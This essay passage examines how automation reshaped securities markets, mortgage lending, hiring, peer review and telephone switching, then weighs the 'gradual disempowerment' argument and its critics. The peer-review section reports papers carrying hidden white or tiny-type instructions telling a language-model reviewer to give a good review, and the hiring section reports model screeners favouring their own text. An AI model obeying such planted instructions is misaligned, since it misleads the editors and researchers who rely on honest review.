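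Kenneth French's narrower estimate is more useful here. He added up what investors in American shares paid in fees, expenses and trading costs, and subtracted what they would have paid if everyone had held an index fund. The difference averaged 0.67 percent of the market's value a year between 1980 and 2006. Each trade became much cheaper over that period, but investors traded far more often and paid more for management, which offset much of the saving. Index funds have since grown and fees have fallen, so the figure is probably lower now.

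This table compares the jobs.

| Job | Direction of change | Strength of the link to automation |
|---|---|---|
| Small trades in large companies | Much cheaper | Strong, though pricing in cents also contributed |
| Large orders | Probably cheaper, but with less gain from fast trading | Moderate |
| Trading when the whole market falls | Unreliable before and after | Moderate for how it fails, weak for how often |
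| Absorbing public news | Faster | Strong |
| Finding out news before companies report it | Less of it | Moderate, with support from one experiment |
| Predicting large companies' earnings | Better, mostly before 1990 | Weak for automated trading |
| Predicting small companies' earnings | Probably worse | Weak |
| Bringing companies to the stock market | About half as many listed as in 1996 | Weak |
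| Keeping down the cost of finance | Little change in over a century | Very weak |

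## Whether the same pattern appears in other institutions

Four features of securities markets seem to have let a series of local decisions change the whole market. Many independent organisations chose the machines, so nobody could test them all together. The machines shared an interface, such as a quote or an order message, so one machine's output became another's input. Because slow firms lost out to faster competitors, a firm with doubts couldn't easily hold back. The people who lost their work had also done useful things that nobody had written down. Specialists, for example, had interpreted orders and policed their colleagues' behaviour.

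People can usually find conditions that fit an outcome they already know, so these four conditions need testing on other institutions. Mortgage lending before 2008 offers the most evidence.

### Mortgage lending

An American loan officer in the 1980s typically judged an applicant from pay slips, a call to the employer and a conversation. During the 1990s, lenders largely replaced this judgment with computer predictions of default. They bought credit scores, which sum up in one number how reliably someone has repaid earlier debts. From 1995, lenders could use programs from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy their mortgages, to find out within minutes whether a loan was acceptable.

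Lenders sold many of these loans for securitisation, in which a bank pools thousands of loans and sells investors claims on the payments. Each sale of a loan used to require a filing at the county records office. In the late 1990s the industry introduced an electronic registry, MERS, to track the sales instead. In *Did technology contribute to the housing boom?*, Lewellen and Williams (2021) used Massachusetts property records to study its effects. The registry made loans cheaper and quicker to sell, and lending grew, mostly because nonbank lenders made more loans to low-income borrowers. Lewellen and Williams also found higher foreclosure rates.

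Each part had a sensible purpose, but few people asked what the parts did together. *The Other Factor In The Housing Boom* (2002), an article from ALTA, the title insurers' trade association, suggested that technology was helping drive record home sales and complained that hardly anyone recognised this.

All four conditions were present. Thousands of lenders bought the systems. The credit score and a few standard entries on a form connected these lenders to investors, and the form had no field for the loan officer's impressions.

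Suppose a call to a loan applicant's employer costs a lender $300 in staff time, and one call in 50 reveals that the applicant is about to lose her job. Refusing her loan avoids a $50,000 loss, so 50 calls cost $15,000 and save $50,000. A lender that keeps its loans gains from making the calls. If it sells its loans at a price based on the credit score, it still pays for the calls, but the buyer gets the savings. Competitors that skip the calls can approve people sooner and charge them less.

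Economists have looked for signs of this around a credit score of 620. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published research in the 1990s showing that about half of defaults came from borrowers who scored below 620. The industry made that score a rule of thumb, and far more people just above it had mortgages than just below it.

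*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, on either side of the credit score above which loans were easier to sell. Borrowers just above that score should default slightly less often, but among loans with little proof of income they defaulted roughly 10 to 25 percent more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked less carefully when they knew a loan would be easy to sell. The effect appeared only where the lender's own enquiries mattered. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) found that subprime lenders had changed their decisions on points they did not report.

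Other economists dispute the cause. They argue that Fannie and Freddie had instructed lenders in their guidelines to examine applicants below 620 more closely. Closer screening would leave safer borrowers just below 620 whether or not anyone sold the loans. In a sample of ordinary loans, they found that defaults jumped at 620 while the share of loans sold did not. The original study's defenders answered that this sample mixed different kinds of loans, and that the rule of thumb applied only to loans with little documentation.

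Both sides think lenders screened applicants less closely above a certain credit score. They disagree about whether lenders did this because they could sell the loans. If not, the cutoff may have been a reasonable way to save effort on safer borrowers.

Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found a related problem in loans made between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation spread, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors. A statistical model fitted to the earlier loans had worked partly because people were still doing the checks it seemed to make unnecessary. It predicted too few defaults among the later loans, especially for borrowers whose forms left out a lot of information.

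This does not explain the whole housing crash. Lenders securitised 65.3 percent of new mortgages by value in 1993 and 67.6 percent in 2006, so securitisation was common long before the worst loans. Federal Reserve economists found that automated approval let borrowers take on more debt relative to income and helped more people own homes, but had no large effect on house prices. They think it may have let the boom of the 2000s grow by making it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on optimistic beliefs about prices.

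The failure also took years to develop, because a borrower may keep paying for a long time after a bad lending decision. People then tried to repair the system. Investors abandoned mortgage securities that had no government backing, and in 2010 Congress required lenders to check that borrowers could repay and most issuers to keep some of the risk. By the test proposed earlier for securities markets, mortgage lending still had its purpose, even though it had done its job very badly.

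### Hiring

In hiring, applicants and employers are automating at the same time. An applicant can have a language model write a cover letter for every vacancy, and an employer who receives too many can have a program rank them. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications on LinkedIn had risen 45 percent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute.

Before language models, it took time to write a cover letter that fitted a particular job, so a good one showed that the applicant wanted the job and understood it. In 2025 the economists Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye studied a large freelancing site that had given workers a tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access wrote letters that matched the advertisements better, and they got more replies. But once the tool was available, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply fell by 51 percent, and employers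 relied more on workers' past jobs.

Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert estimated how such a change could affect who gets hired. They built a model of the market using data from Freelancer.com, then removed the information that employers got from letters before language models. In the model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The model assumes that employers learn nothing from letters, so employers who find other evidence should do better. New workers would do worse if that evidence is a record of previous jobs.

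Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang reported in 2025 that language models screening résumés tended to choose ones they had written themselves over human-written ones of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Applicants would therefore gain from guessing which model an employer used, much as companies learned which words trading programs counted as negative. Employers who know about this bias can reduce it, since simple changes cut it by more than half.

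Automating the interview had the opposite effect. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, in which a human recruiter or a voice program conducted the interview and people still made the hiring decisions. The program's interviews led to 12 percent more job offers than human interviews did, and 17 percent more workers still in the job after a month. The program made applicants talk, which gave recruiters new information about them, whereas the letter-writing tools removed information that employers had been using.

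Hiring clearly meets the first two conditions. It fits the third less well, because an employer can usually take another week to decide without losing everything. The fourth needs rewording, because the useful unrecorded work in hiring was the applicant's effort, which nobody did as a job.

### Scientific peer review

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers before accepting them. The reviewers are usually unpaid. Writing a report used to require them to read the paper closely, but it may no longer do so.

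Much of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its peer reviews. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that reviewers had used language models for at least 15.8 percent of its 2024 reviews. Papers near the borderline were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had received one of these reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference. It classed 21 percent of the reviews and about 1 percent of the submitted papers as entirely machine-written, and found signs of machine help in more than half of the reviews. The two estimates used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much the use of language models grew. Pangram also has a commercial interest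 in finding machine-written text.

Some authors have started writing for automated reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers, by researchers at 14 institutions, with hidden instructions telling a language model to give a good review. The instructions were in white or tiny type, so a human reviewer would not have seen them.

Language models have weakened the connection between good writing and careful work in research papers, as they have in cover letters. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in Science in December 2025 that researchers who began using language models posted more papers, with increases ranging from about a third to more than a half depending on the repository. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in papers written without a model's help, but with a worse chance in papers that showed signs of such help. Editors therefore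 have more papers to assess and can rely less on the quality of the writing to judge them.

But language models can also improve reviews. In an experiment with about 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, some reviewers received automated comments on vague or mistaken passages in their drafts, and 27 percent of those reviewers made revisions. The program checked the drafts, but reviewers still had to read the papers.

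Peer review could lose some of the reading that reviewers do, which goes unrecorded. Nobody has measured how much worse science becomes when reviewers read less, and human committees still make the final decisions at these conferences. The automated parts of peer review are starting to respond to each other, but that doesn't yet show that the institution has changed what it does.

### Telephone switching

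Automating telephone exchanges did not change their purpose. Operators once connected every call by hand. According to the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, operators made up over half the workforce of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. Inventors had built automatic switches by the 1890s, but AT&T didn't start installing them until the late 1910s and took about 60 years to finish.

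Feigenbaum and Gross found that the delay arose partly because so much else depended on the operators. Billing, the layout of the network and the way customers placed calls had all developed around the manual switchboard. AT&T adapted the switch and the company to each other before it automated on a large scale. It could do this because it owned the lines, the exchanges and most of the telephones, and no rival would take its customers if it spent ten years getting the parts to work together.

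Telephone operators also did unrecorded work. In small towns they told callers the time, tracked down the doctor and raised the alarm for fires. Some of this work came back as separate services, such as recorded time announcements and, from 1968, the 911 emergency number. So losing unrecorded work isn't enough to change what an institution is for. The telephone system lacked the other conditions, which were independent adopters and competition that put the slow at a disadvantage.

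Having a single owner may matter less than having a purpose that is easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a call has gone through, so AT&T would have noticed quickly if its machines had stopped connecting calls. By contrast, it takes years to find out whether a share price was right or a loan was sound.

Central planning did not prevent the parts from failing together either. On January 15, 1990, one of AT&T's long-distance switches in New York shut down briefly and recovered. Its recovery messages triggered a software fault in neighbouring switches, which shut down, recovered and sent out the same messages. All 114 switches ran the same software. The trouble lasted nine hours, until AT&T's engineers reduced the load and changed the software. They had the authority to do this on every switch, whereas nobody had that kind of control over the programs trading on May 6, 2010.

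Automation worked out worse for the operators than for the telephone system. Feigenbaum and Gross found that ten years after a city's exchange was automated, its former operators were more likely to have lower-paid work or none. Later generations of young women found other jobs, such as office and restaurant work. The most ambitious version of the argument about gradual automation concerns a future in which people cannot find other work.

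### The argument from needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. If machines take over that work step by step, the institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if every machine does what its owner asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies dangers of this kind separately from misuse and from machines that don't follow instructions, because no single actor intends them.

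The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though imperfectly and with nothing in their nature to guarantee it. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying to, because the institutions need people in order to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

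| | Why it needs people now | What could loosen the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell | Machines do the work, and less income goes to wages |
| State | It needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | Taxes come from machines' output, and machines do the policing |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | Machines create, choose and pass on ideas |

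Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from wages. A policy that drives a tenth of workers out of the country costs it $8 billion a year. If wages later supply only $10 billion of the $100 billion, the same policy costs $1 billion. The government then has much less financial reason to avoid the policy, even if the law and the voters are the same. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups.

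Competition creates pressure to automate. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences fears falling behind. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result or any machine seeking power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which managers hand over decisions to avoid a commercial disadvantage and then need more AI to keep pace. Eventually people lose the skills to take the work back, and markets can't be separated from AI without risking collapse.

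Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not rescue the economy, or voters the state, because connected institutions can harm one another as easily as they can help. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both laws and attitudes. A rescue can also move the problem elsewhere. If people without wages live on government payments, the government gains power over them just as it stops depending on their taxes.

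In the milder outcome, people stay rich but gradually lose influence, while in the worse one they can no longer afford land, energy or food. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on machines need not lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence.

### Who would lose power

The most direct objection is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the argument, accepts that wages might disappear but says the income would go to the human owners of capital. They could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever the machines earned. The likely result would be extreme inequality among people, with a small group still in charge. The critic doubts that the few dozen leaders of the main countries and AI companies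 would all let themselves lose power while truthful machines were warning them about it. He guesses that such a loss of power is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by machines with the wrong goals.

The paper's lead author answered online that owning something in name can mean little in practice. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, though he has almost no say in the spending. Property also depends on a state to enforce it, and culture shapes what owners want. A co-author added that someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, which would no longer be true.

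The example of the king is weaker than it looks because, as a participant in the same discussion pointed out, English kings noticed they were losing power. One was beheaded and another was deposed before the rest learned to give way. A better example is the English landed aristocracy, which Kulveit and colleagues take from the writer Beren Millidge. The aristocrats kept their estates during the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs, because the new wealth came from elsewhere. But that wealth went to other people, as the critic expects it will again.

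The critic also thinks a slow problem leaves time to respond. That assumes people can agree on what is going wrong, and they still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash. The critic adds that handing decisions to machines could be good if the machines make better ones. This was true in securities markets, where investors gained when computers replaced specialists who had traded ahead of them.

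### Would people resist?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He says that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who see what is happening, organise and resist. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters whose 2023 strike won limits on the use of AI. Workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the Luddites did.

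Jedlička also doubts that the change would be global and uniform, because the United States, the European Union and China have such different laws and institutions. Early decisions can fix a path for decades, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks. He expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse. Even before powerful AI arrives, fear of it could cause what he calls a "social singularity", an upheaval that changes how people develop the technology.

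This criticism is strong against anyone who treats the outcome as settled, but it is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues' paper as a whole, which proposes limits on AI's role, taxes on its revenue and faster democratic processes, and says that people can still intervene. On resistance, they argue that every limit gives up some economic value, so firms will try to get round it and countries without it will grow faster. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that suppressed unrest can strengthen those already in power. He does not estimate how likely any of the branches is.

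The securities markets offer some evidence on resistance to automation. The NYSE's members were rich, organised and in control of the Exchange, yet they only delayed it and partly changed its form. New York and London started with different laws and kinds of dealer, but both ended up with electronic order books. Even Taiwan gave up its periodic auctions for continuous trading. Competition for orders made these markets more alike, which favours Kulveit and colleagues' view. But these were disputes within one industry, over a change that made trading cheaper for most customers. Far more people would have a reason to fight a change that took away most people's wages.

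### What the securities case adds

The stock market supports one part of the argument, that a change can happen without a plan. It also shows how a group's power can depend on being needed. The NYSE protected its specialists while it could not trade without them, and stopped once Regulation NMS had made them a handicap.

The Exchange relied on specialists but was supposed to serve investors, and most investors got a better deal on ordinary trades once it relied on specialists less. An institution that relies on human work may serve its workers at the public's expense, so replacing them can improve it. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this when they say they aren't claiming that existing institutions are just.

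Trading firms also still needed people as customers. They no longer needed the specialist's labour, but they could not earn anything without investors' money, most of which came from people's wages and savings. The general argument concerns what happens when people lose their wages too, and the history of securities markets offers no test of that.

People still own the shares, the exchanges and the trading firms, so the profits of automation went to other people. That fits the critic's prediction that power would become concentrated better than it fits the idea that everyone would lose power. Index funds have partly separated ownership from control, but the fund managers who vote the shares are also people.

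Regulators can also halt trading, which shows that people still have authority over the market, even if they could no longer run it by hand. By the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, this is a long way from permanent disempowerment, because Congress and the SEC can still rewrite the rules, as they did in 1975, 1996 and 2005. But they have been slow, as the 14-year wait for a single record of orders showed.
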